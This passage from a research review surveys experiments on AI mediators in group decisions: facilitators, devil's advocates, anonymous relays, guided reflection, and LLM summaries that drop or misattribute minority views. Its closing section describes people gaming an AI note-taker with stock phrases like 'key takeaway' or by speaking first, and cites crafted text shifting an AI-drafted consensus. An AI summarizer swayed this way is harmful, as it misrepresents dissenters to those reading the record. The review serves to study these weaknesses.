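The facilitator's summaries may have helped groups use what they knew. They listed how many exceptional, good and average ratings had come up for each candidate. Since the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, a complete and accurate summary would have made the answer nearly obvious. GPT-5 could write such a summary by counting the ratings mentioned, without knowing the right candidate in advance.

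### Why the other experiment found no gain

In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, the odds of choosing the best option were about 0.65 times as high with the AI facilitator as without it. In the hiring experiment, they were 2.69 times as high. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (a direct comparison of the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.01), but the studies differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences mattered.

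| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Initial preferences | All for the same wrong option | One each for A, B and C |
| Rule for finding the best option | None stated | Most exceptional ratings |
| Pay | $3.75 | $2.80, plus $1.50 each if all three chose correctly |
| Counted as correct if | Most members reported the best city as the group's decision | All three voted for the best candidate |
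| Timing of interventions | Every 90 seconds | When a score exceeded 70 |
| Types of intervention | Prompts and summaries | Prompts, summaries and counterarguments |
| Did the facilitator know who held which kinds of facts? | No | Yes, but private ones knew only about their own member |

How correct decisions were counted probably explains part of the contrast. In the city experiment, members reported what their group had decided, and 254 of the 281 groups gave a unanimous answer. A facilitator therefore had little room to improve agreement, and greater agreement may have produced most of the gain in the hiring experiment.

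The bonus gave members of the hiring groups another reason to agree. Someone who still preferred C after the others had settled on A could earn nothing extra by voting for C. Groups in all three conditions had the same bonus, so it can't have produced the gain by itself. But it may have made members more willing to act on a summary that showed A in the lead.

The stated rule is probably just as important, because it let a hiring group that had all the facts settle its disagreement by counting. A list of pros and cons could not settle a city group's disagreement, since members still had to decide whether friendly residents mattered more than traffic. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, proposed that groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Most committees are more like the city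 groups, since they have no agreed rule for combining price, quality and trust.

Groups also did better at hiring tasks when their members disagreed at the start. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three, without AI, make a similar choice among three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups whose members each preferred a different candidate found the best one, compared with only 5% of those that began split two to one and none of those that began unanimous. But when all three members prefer different candidates, one of them must already prefer the best, so it was unclear whether groups benefited from the disagreement or just from having a member who already preferred the best candidate.

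*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) separated the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who is right by giving 135 groups of three a fourth candidate to consider. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed did better even if everyone was wrong, mainly because they discussed the facts more intensively, and they did better still if one member was right. Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment had found no benefit from disagreement, but its method was less precise.

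These studies explain why some groups find the answer without help, but they don't show that a facilitator is more useful to a group that disagrees. A facilitator might be more useful there, because someone in every hiring group had a reason to argue for A from the start, and the facilitator only had to keep the group considering that argument. In the city groups, all five members initially leaned toward Myloria, so a case against it had to come from facts that nobody was inclined to emphasize.

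Group size may have mattered too, since three people have fewer views to reconcile than five. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the facilitator's design may explain their result, because it combined three kinds of intervention and timed them to the conversation. That is plausible, but they compared the whole design with no facilitator, so they can't tell whether the counterarguments or the timing had any effect. GPT-5 may also have been better than GPT-4o at following the discussion.

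No experiment has isolated any of these explanations for the difference between the two results. A useful test would run the GPT-5 system on the city task and tell a random half of the groups how to score the cities. If only those groups improved, the stated scoring rule would probably explain the difference. Until then, the hiring result is a reason for optimism about groups that disagree at the start and know how to recognize the best answer, but a much weaker reason for optimism about other groups.

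### Other experiments with scored outcomes

An AI mediator can also bring in facts that no member has. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four or five baseball fans to forecast that evening's games. In half of the trials, an AI agent called Scout followed the chat, looked for gaps in the group's knowledge, searched the web and posted what it found. Scout contributed information of its own, so the experiment did not test whether an AI can help people pool what they already know.

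Groups picked the winner 76.4% of the time with Scout and 60.0% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050). The average error of their forecasts, which also took the margin of victory into account, fell by 25%. Scout did not help groups predict whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line. When the researchers analyzed both kinds of forecast together, the improvement in picking winners was no longer significant (p = 0.073). Scout could search the open internet, so it may have found expert predictions or betting odds as well as facts about the players. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, a company with a commercial interest in such agents.

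Giving each member their own AI has had less clear benefits in bargaining. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared an AI that advised people, one that coached them and one that negotiated for them, and measured groups' total gains. The adviser and the coach made no detectable difference. Groups gained somewhat more when members could delegate negotiation to the AI, but the result was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Each AI served its own user, and the members' interests conflicted, unlike those of a hiring group that shares a bonus.

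How an AI teammate behaves can also change how a discussion feels. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed 905 people in three-person chats in August and September 2025 without telling them that some of their teammates were AIs. Participants were not good at spotting the AIs. AIs that challenged their teammates lowered psychological safety and the quality of the discussion, while supportive AIs improved its quality without affecting safety. One task, ranking items for survival in the cold, was scored against an expert solution. But participants ranked the items alone before and after the discussion, so the scores measure what individuals learned, not what the group would have decided.

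## Reducing pressure to conform: counterarguments, anonymous relays and private preparation

Helen distrusts contractor B, where Ruth's brother works. Instead of asking for her opinion in front of everyone, an AI mediator could make it easier for her to disagree in three ways. It could make its own case against B, so that Helen isn't the only one raising doubts. It could let her send her objection privately, then reword it and post it as its own. Or it could help all three members think more widely about the choice, before or during the discussion, so that they are more open to an objection.

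### An AI that argues against the consensus

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had a language model play devil's advocate in groups that were already getting help from an AI, because such groups don't always use that help well. The task was to predict risks, so the researchers could check the answers. According to a summary in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), the devil's advocate led groups to examine information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

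Lee and colleagues designed their devil's advocate for groups in which some members have power over others. It runs on GPT-4o and posts once every eight turns, so each of the four members can comment about twice between posts. For each post, the model first summarizes whatever position at least two members share, along with their reasons. Using a separate prompt, it then drafts a message that begins by agreeing with something people have said and follows with a gentle challenge, usually a question. The software compares the draft with earlier messages to avoid repetition.

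In the roof committee, such an AI might write, "B's price is attractive. What would we do if the roof leaked after the first winter?" This is a content intervention, because it raises a consideration against B.

### An AI that relays a private objection

An anonymous comment box doesn't hide much in a small group. If an unsigned objection to B appeared in the committee's chat, Ruth would know that it came from Omar or Helen. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a relay designed to hide even the fact that a member disagrees. The dissenter writes privately to the AI, which paraphrases the message and posts it as its own opinion at its next turn. When no private message is waiting, the AI posts a counterargument of its own. The group therefore sees regular objections from the AI and can't tell which ones came from a person. The designers expected this to make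 dissenters feel safer.

### The experiment with seniors and juniors

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a test of both designs with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups of four. They randomly assigned three members of each group to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior." Each group had 20 minutes of text chat to choose an employee to promote and another 20 minutes to choose a contractor. Both tasks offered a safe option, a bold option and an unattractive compromise. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold decision, so the junior usually started as a minority of one.

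To make disagreement risky, the researchers said the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, although everyone eventually received the same pay. The chat labeled every message as coming from a senior, the junior or the AI.

Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with it. The AI posted only its own counterarguments in 12 groups, and also relayed the junior's private messages in the other 12. Only the junior knew about the relay. The table shows juniors' averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

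| Juniors' ratings and activity | No AI (24 juniors) | Counterarguments (12) | Relay and counterarguments (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalization | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

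Juniors with the relay felt significantly less safe and more marginalized than they did without AI. Juniors whose AI posted only counterarguments felt less marginalized and more satisfied, with no detectable change in safety. Seniors felt safe in every condition. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, found that AIs that challenged their teammates lowered psychological safety, but those AIs were not identified as AIs, while this one was labeled as an AI and asked polite questions.

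Lee and colleagues conclude that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages with the relay as without AI. They typed more characters, but the increase was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The character count may also include what they typed privately to the AI, so they did not necessarily say more to the group.

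Overall, about 80% of decisions matched what the seniors preferred. Lee and Lee (2026) conclude in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that neither design was enough to change what groups decided.

### Why the relay may have backfired

Interviews after the experiment suggest that seniors gave the AI's messages little weight. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the AI came up with the argument, the junior lost nothing if the seniors ignored it. But with the relay, the junior saw their own argument ignored and could not defend it as theirs without giving up their anonymity. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for their opinion, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

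This could explain how people might write more and still feel less safe. A private channel gives a junior a second place to write and a reason to spell out an objection in full. One senior also thought the junior spoke up more because the AI seemed to be on the junior's side. But the researchers measured safety by asking whether people felt comfortable expressing their opinions in the group, and that depends on how the group responds. A junior who sees the seniors dismiss an objection from the AI learns that they would probably dismiss it from the junior too.

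The relay was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI and what to say openly. They then waited up to eight turns for their message to appear, and the conversation might have moved on by then. One junior complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal.

Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders preview and edit the paraphrase and choose when to post it. They also suggest requiring every member to reply briefly to the AI's objections before a vote, which would make an objection harder to ignore without revealing who sent it. They have not tested either idea, and members may give an empty reply, such as "noted," only to meet the requirement.

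### How much 24 groups can establish

Only 12 juniors used the relay, and 12 others had counterarguments alone. Their safety ratings were 3.17 with the relay and 4.08 with counterarguments alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 points lower with the relay to 0.7 points higher, so the comparison can't rule out that the two designs affect safety equally.

The researchers got a clearer result by comparing each junior's rating with the same person's rating after the discussion without AI. This method is better because it removes stable differences between people. However, their statistical model combined juniors with seniors, whose ratings varied only about half as much, so it probably understates the uncertainty about juniors. They also measured safety and marginalization with one question each and tested 12 other ratings, which makes it more likely that some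 differences arose by chance.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of counterarguments, appears to describe the same 12 groups as the 2026 paper, so it is not an independent replication. Its average safety ratings with the AI match those in the 2026 paper to two decimal places, for both juniors and seniors. The pilot reported on 48 people, again in groups of three seniors, one junior and GPT-4o. Counterarguments made both juniors and seniors more satisfied and did not significantly change how safe they felt.

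The pilot is still useful because it gives those 12 juniors' average safety without AI, which was 3.67 and rose slightly to 4.08 with counterarguments. The table above seems to show a slight fall only because its figure of 4.25 also includes the juniors who later used the relay or had already used it. If the groups are the same, those other juniors must have averaged about 4.83 without AI, since the average of 3.67 and 4.83 is 4.25. Their safety then fell by about 1.7 points with the relay, a large drop. Part of it may be chance, because a group that scores unusually high on one occasion tends to score closer to average on another.

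The experiment is a good reason not to assume that anonymity makes people feel safe, but it is much weaker evidence that relays do harm in general. The juniors risked a small bonus among strangers they would never meet again. An employee who could lose their job by objecting might accept being ignored to stay anonymous.

### Private reflection before a discussion

Members can also prepare in private and then speak for themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that asks people questions to help them examine their own views. This is closer to a process intervention, because the AI is meant to draw out people's reasoning without supplying arguments.

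The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 1,465 people in the United States, of whom 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. First, everyone read a neutral summary of the policy and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

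- In 128 groups, each member chatted privately with Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights.
- In 132 groups, each member wrote answers to a fixed set of questions without AI.
- In 131 groups, each member watched an unrelated video.

Both the AI and the written questions prompted people to say what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone with the opposite view might reason. The AI had instructions to stay neutral and keep each reply to two or three sentences.

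### What the Discourse Quality Index scores

The researchers compared the discussions using an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists published in 2003 to assess political debate. The adapted version scores each relevant message on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Lowest and highest scores | What earns the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 to 1 | Responding to what others have said |
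| Level of justification | 0 to 3 | Giving at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0 to 2 | Appealing to the common good or to helping the worst off |
| Respect for groups | 0 to 2 | Saying something positive about people the policy affects |
| Respect for demands | 0 to 2 | Saying something positive about others' proposals |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 to 3 | Acknowledging an opposing argument and valuing it |
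| Constructive politics | 0 to 2 | Seeking agreement or a compromise on the policy itself |

If Helen wrote only "I'm against B," she would get no points for justification or constructive politics. She would score much higher if she wrote, "Ruth is right that B is cheaper, but without a guarantee we'd have to pay for any leak ourselves. Could we ask B for one?" A group's score is the average of the total scores of its relevant messages. The index does not measure whether the group is right, whether everyone spoke, or whether a minority view affected the decision.

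### Better discussion after talking to the AI

Groups whose members had talked to the AI scored 0.23 points higher (0.31 standard deviations) than groups that had watched the video, and 0.19 points higher (0.27 standard deviations) than groups that had reflected in writing. The first difference means that about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if the AI had made no difference. Written reflection did not detectably improve discussion.

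No single dimension was significantly better after AI reflection than after the video, so the gain seems to come from small improvements on several. People who had talked to the AI gave significantly better justifications than those who had reflected in writing.

The Gemma model that guided people's reflection also scored their messages, so it could have given higher scores to a style it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, and found that the average scores for each group were strongly correlated (0.88). They also had people rate 108 messages. On the 89 that both Gemma and the human raters considered relevant, total scores had a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was close to zero (0.05) on respect for groups, although people and Gemma gave the same score to 73% of messages. On respect for counterarguments, they gave the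 same score only 43% of the time. The index is therefore a rough measure of how well people treat opposing arguments, which matters a great deal to dissenters.

The AI seemed to help only groups whose members started with opposing views. In those 303 groups, it raised quality by 0.38 standard deviations (0.27 points) compared with the video. In the other 88 groups, it made no detectable difference (0.03 points). This may be because a group that already agrees has fewer counterarguments to respect and less need for compromise. However, most of those 88 groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may also have mattered. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the two effects differ (a rough comparison gives a p-value of about 0.18).

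### Changing one's mind in private

Talking to the AI also seems to have led some people to reconsider before the discussion instead of in front of the group. Before the discussion, 30% of those who talked to the AI had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who reflected in writing and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their ratings by about the same amount on average, and in similar directions.

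Private preparation could reduce pressure to conform, since people who have already worked out their reasons may be less likely to adopt the group's view just because others hold it. But Li and colleagues did not measure conformity, and the members of their groups did not differ in seniority. Members' opinions did move closer together during discussion, especially after reflection with the AI. They gave these opinions in a survey, not in front of the group, so the shift was probably more than compliance. It is unclear whether better arguments or the wish to fit in caused it.

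People who answered the written questions alone took slightly more extreme positions than people who watched the video, even though they became less confident that they understood the policy, which might be expected to make them more open-minded. Li and colleagues note that people who reason alone tend to collect arguments for what they already believe. Asking everyone to think about the choice before a meeting could therefore harden disagreements unless someone or something questions their reasoning.

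In each group, everyone prepared in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether it would help if only Helen talked to the AI. She might put her case better, but Ruth and Omar would be no more willing to listen.

### Balanced arguments during a discussion

Members can only reflect on what they know or can imagine. Another 2026 experiment, *Consensus or Diversity?* by Xia, Wang and colleagues, tested an AI that adds views missing from the discussion. The researchers started with a climate policy survey of more than 12,000 people in the Netherlands. Software grouped respondents with similar answers, and a language model wrote a profile of each group's beliefs, motives and arguments. During a discussion, the AI chose the profile whose perspective seemed most clearly absent. It then looked up relevant evidence, described a person with that profile to the group, and made the counterarguments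 that person might make.

The researchers compared this AI with one that summarized agreements and disagreements and then suggested a compromise. Both ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 and drew on the same collection of evidence. When most members of a group lean the same way, a compromise between them is likely to lean that way too, even though the compromise-seeking AI was not instructed to support the group's leaning.

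The participants were sixteen master's students in four groups of four. Each group had one 15-minute discussion with each AI. One discussion was about making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other was about expanding wind power in the North Sea. After every two and a half minutes of chat, the discussion paused for half a minute while the AI posted a message. Students privately rated each policy before and after discussing it.

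With the compromise-seeking AI, two of the four groups became more extreme on average, in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group where three of the four members initially opposed the policy. With the AI that added missing views, most groups became more moderate, and fewer individuals moved in their group's initial direction. Students also rated this AI higher for broadening the arguments (5.17 against 3.98) and for reducing the pressure to match others' opinions (4.50 against 3.86).

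These results could easily be due to chance. If each group were equally likely to become more extreme or more moderate, two of four would become more extreme on average, and at least three of four would become more moderate 31% of the time. The experiment also had no discussions without AI, so it can't show whether seeking compromise made polarization worse or just failed to prevent it. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive and not conclusive.

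Even a large experiment with the same result would not show that the more moderate groups had better opinions. People can become more extreme because they have learned more, as in Stasser and Titus's example of group polarization.

### Artificial and authentic dissent

A common objection to devil's advocates is that dissent carries weight partly because somebody believes it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* notes that people may argue badly for a position they don't hold, and *Improving deliberation* reports mixed evidence on whether human devil's advocates help groups. An AI might seem even less worth listening to, since it has no stake in the decision.

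The experiments by Lee and colleagues give this objection some support. One senior in their 2025 pilot found the AI useful at first as a trigger for thinking, but increasingly ignored it. Others noticed that it did not hold a steady position, and a person who did the same would soon lose credibility too. The AI changes position because it is designed to always argue against whatever most members currently think. If the roof committee switched from B to A, the AI would begin to find fault with A.

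An AI may avoid some of the problems that human advocates have, because it can write a strong argument without believing it and has no friendships or career to protect. This may solve the problem of weak arguments, but it doesn't make people take the arguments seriously.

Another reply is that artificial dissent can help without persuading anyone. One junior said they did not feel like the only one who stood out, because the AI also disagreed. If the AI helps mainly by making disagreement seem normal, it matters less whether the seniors find its arguments convincing. But juniors were much more satisfied with the outcome when the AI gave counterarguments, even though most groups still did what the seniors wanted. An organization could therefore use such an AI to make people happier about being overruled without giving them more influence.

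Xia and colleagues offer a partial answer by taking their AI's arguments from views that real people had expressed in a survey, so the disagreement is real even though the speaker is artificial. Even so, students thought the AI did more to broaden the arguments than to ease social pressure. The researchers suggest that a profile on a screen lacks the social presence of a group member.

The relay has the opposite problem, because it presents an authentic objection as an artificial one. The group doesn't know that a colleague holds the objection, and knowing this might have made it persuasive. Lee and Lee argue that designers have confused anonymity with authenticity. A dissenter who speaks through an AI is protected from retaliation, but can't get credit for a good point or build a reputation for judgment. Responsibility also becomes unclear. One participant asked who would be to blame if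 something the AI said changed the decision.

A relay may also be unfair to everyone else. The seniors in the experiment did not know that some of the AI's opinions might belong to the junior. Telling all staff about the relay would be more honest, but people would then try to guess who had sent each of the AI's objections. Members of the majority could also use the relay. Ruth could send the AI arguments for B, and Omar and Helen might take its apparently independent support as a reason to agree with her.

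Private reflection avoids most of these difficulties because members object in their own names and for their own reasons. But it doesn't protect them when they speak up. After seven minutes with an AI, Helen might know exactly why she distrusts contractor B and still not want to tell Ruth.

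## Summarizing a discussion: whose views stay in the record

Suppose Helen does object to contractor B in front of the others. Next month, the cooperative's board will approve or reject the committee's choice after reading half a page of minutes. If an AI mediator writes those minutes and leaves out her objection, speaking up will have done her little good.

Most current summarizers are language models that receive the whole transcript with a short instruction and write new sentences. Older software mostly copied the sentences it scored as most important, so the summaries read badly but kept the speakers' own words. Language models write more fluently, but unless someone builds in an extra step, they don't first list the views and mark which ones to keep, so readers have to check the transcript to see what was left out.

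### How one objection gets lost

The committee meets in person, and software transcribes the meeting. Ruth opens by saying that B is cheaper and can start in May. Omar adds that B returns his calls. Helen says that B's guarantee excludes leaks around the chimney, which is where the roof leaks now, and that she won't agree to B until it covers them in writing. Omar says that the guarantee also lasts only five years. Ruth returns to the price and the May start, and the meeting ends.

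| Kind of loss | What the minutes might say |
|---|---|
| Selection | The committee favored B for its price, early start and good communication. |
| Merging | Helen and Omar found B's guarantee too limited. |
| Vague wording | Helen raised some concerns about B's guarantee. |
| Wrong attribution | Ruth will not agree to B until its guarantee covers the chimney. |

The merged version hides that Helen and Omar want different things. B could satisfy Omar by offering ten years and still refuse to pay for the leak. The vague version reports Helen's condition as a worry, so the board won't know that one of the three members has withheld her agreement. Helen spoke in the middle, which may make any of these losses more likely.

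A model's summary may keep a point that only one person made. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that how often a kind of information appears in a set of documents does not by itself predict whether models' summaries include it. For example, summaries of clinical trials consistently covered adverse effects, although only 26% of the documents did. A model might therefore keep Helen's condition because minutes usually record conditions. But a model learns what to include from other texts, and the committee may have different priorities.

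*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes tests of meeting software in which speech recognition sometimes joined one person's short remark to another's longer one, crediting it to the wrong speaker. The summarizer also wrote in such general terms that differences between speakers disappeared. The developers told the model to use more specific words and to credit each important opinion only to the person who mainly expressed it. This makes the minutes clearer, but it can also make a dissenter look isolated. If Omar had backed Helen about the chimney, minutes written this way would still have named only her.

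Common automatic measures of summary quality can miss when a summary credits a view to the wrong person. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. They used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions but kept nearly all the right words scored 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

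### Summarizing thousands of opinions

Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested AI summaries on a much larger scale in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025). They asked 3,000 people in the United States for a written opinion on one of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion on a question, read a summary and rated it from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Each also compared it with a second summary.

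The researchers used these answers to train a small language model as a judge. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the ratings that person would give the summary. This let them score summaries by 18 models against every opinion without recruiting more people. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then leveled off at about 100.

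To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and counted people as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. According to the trained judge, every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was as large as 0.08 on whether tariffs would help or harm the country, and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the smaller number of minority opinions on that question.

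On the five-point scale that people used, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points and a gap of 0.02 is less than 0.2 points, because the judge's scale compresses eight rating points into the range from 0 to 1. The larger gap is about as large as the difference in overall scores between the best and worst of the 18 models.

A second analysis covered all ten questions. Opinions that software flagged as unlike the rest scored 0.036 lower on average. For opinions chosen at random, the difference was only 0.001, so chance can't explain the gap. But even a fair summary might produce a gap, because a summary that reflects how common each view is will give less space to rare ones. The results therefore don't show that the summaries gave minority opinions less than their share.

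### How far to trust an automatic judge

Zhu and colleagues trained their own judge because general-purpose models were poor at predicting how people would rate summaries. Without examples, the models' ratings from a particular person's point of view never correlated above 0.4 with that person's own. The trained judge averaged about 0.48, and the next best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. Examples helped with some ratings. After seeing five, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on how well a summary represented someone, close to the trained judge's 0.50. Newer models may do better.

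General-purpose judges can also be inconsistent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. When the models had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its verdict in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

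The trained judge's correlation of 0.50 means that it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how well people felt represented. It is therefore better for comparing averages over hundreds of opinions, where random errors largely cancel out, than for checking whether one summary represented Helen.

Systematic errors in the judge's scores don't cancel out. If the judge gave low scores to unusual opinions regardless of what the summary said, the scores would show a minority gap even if none existed. Researchers could rule this out by showing people with minority views the summaries of their own opinions and asking whether they felt represented. In the minority study, only the judge scored the summaries.

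It also performs poorly on new subjects. On two questions outside its training data, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlations with people's ratings fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A city would need to collect ratings from residents before relying on it to check a summary of their views on a new park.

### Whether order matters

When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B summarize 500 or 1,000 comments, a comment's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. Yet they still warn in their abstract that summaries may depend on the order of the opinions, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats this as a finding.

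Order did matter in a test with much shorter lists. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, assembled 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in BERTScore, the measure of closeness in meaning, and its effect on shared wording and factual consistency was not significant.

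Repetition may explain the different results. Among 1,000 comments, most views recur throughout the list, so a model that neglects one part of it will probably find the same view elsewhere. In Ma's test, each stance appeared in only one article. Helen's objection is closer to that case, because nobody else mentions the chimney. Small meetings may therefore be more vulnerable to order effects than large consultations.

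### Speakers missing from parliamentary summaries

Cunningham and colleagues studied debates, where a summary should name speakers as well as cover their views. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006, and had five models summarize each debate. To find out what remained of each speech, they gave another model only the summary, asked it to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared the reconstruction with the original. A speaker scores badly if the summary leaves them out or credits their points to someone else. People who checked 30 of these reconstructions found 96% of them accurate.

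In ordinary summaries, the two Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two smaller models with downloadable weights, favored late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order for any of them.

The researchers then tried hierarchical summarizing. In the one-level version, the model summarizes each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combines the results. In the two-level version, before combining the results, the model also writes one summary of all the positions, another of all the arguments, and so on. The table shows the scores that the study's regression coefficients imply for the first, middle and last speakers, where higher scores mean better representation.

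| Model | Ordinary: first | Middle | Last | Two-level: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two-level method improved the representation of middle speakers with every model. With GPT-5 and the Claude models, first speakers were represented less well, and with Haiku they lost more than middle speakers gained. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 became fairer mainly by representing everyone about equally badly. The one-level version significantly reduced order effects only with GPT-5. It increased order effects with Phi-4 and Gemma 3, so a group can't assume that every way of dividing the task into steps will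 help.

Hierarchical summarizing did not solve two other problems. Speakers of languages with less text online were less well represented, even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations, though the measure is less reliable in those languages. The Claude models also represented left-of-center parties better, mostly because they omitted more of what other parties said, not because they misstated it. Phi-4 showed a similar bias, but only once the hierarchical method kept it from leaving out so many speakers.

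### Extracting opinions before writing

In another approach, the model that writes the summary doesn't decide what to include. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests this on film reviews, which often conflict. A model first records whether each reviewer was positive or negative about seven aspects of the film, such as plot and pacing. An algorithm then finds the overall description that disagrees least with all the reviews, and a language model puts it into prose.

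The researchers compared this with giving a model all the reviews and asking it to combine them. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of 10.

| Model | Covers the main opinions: fused directly | Extracted first | Shows disagreement: fused directly | Extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
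| Qwen3-14B | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Extracting opinions before summarizing helped the Llama models a lot, made little difference to the Qwen models, and made GPT-5 worse at showing where reviewers disagreed. These scores come from the kind of general-purpose judge that Zhu and colleagues found unreliable, but the researchers also read summaries for 50 films themselves and reached similar conclusions.

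The method also doesn't guarantee that a minority view survives. Suppose three reviewers liked a film's pacing and two didn't. An algorithm that picks the verdict contradicting the fewest reviewers will call the pacing good, and the summary will omit the other two reviewers' view unless the algorithm passes on the counts as well. A fixed list of aspects can leave views out too. A list for contractors that covered only price, timing and communication would have no place for Helen's point about the chimney.

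### Speaking for the note-taker

Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, warn that when people know software will write the record, they will learn to tailor what they say to the software instead of their colleagues. They might announce a "key takeaway" or an "action item," because minutes often have headings with those names. They might also use short sentences, repeat themselves, and speak early or when the topic changes. Ruth could open the meeting with "The key takeaway is that B can start in May." If the mediator recaps during the meeting, her phrase could also anchor the rest of the discussion.

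The article warns of these tactics but reports no test of them in meetings. The evidence partly supports the warning. Speaking first helped with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Claude models, but Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late speakers, so a tactic that works on one note-taker could fail on another. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) demonstrated a cruder form of manipulation, in which one participant's specially written text could shift an AI-drafted consensus, especially when opinion was evenly split.

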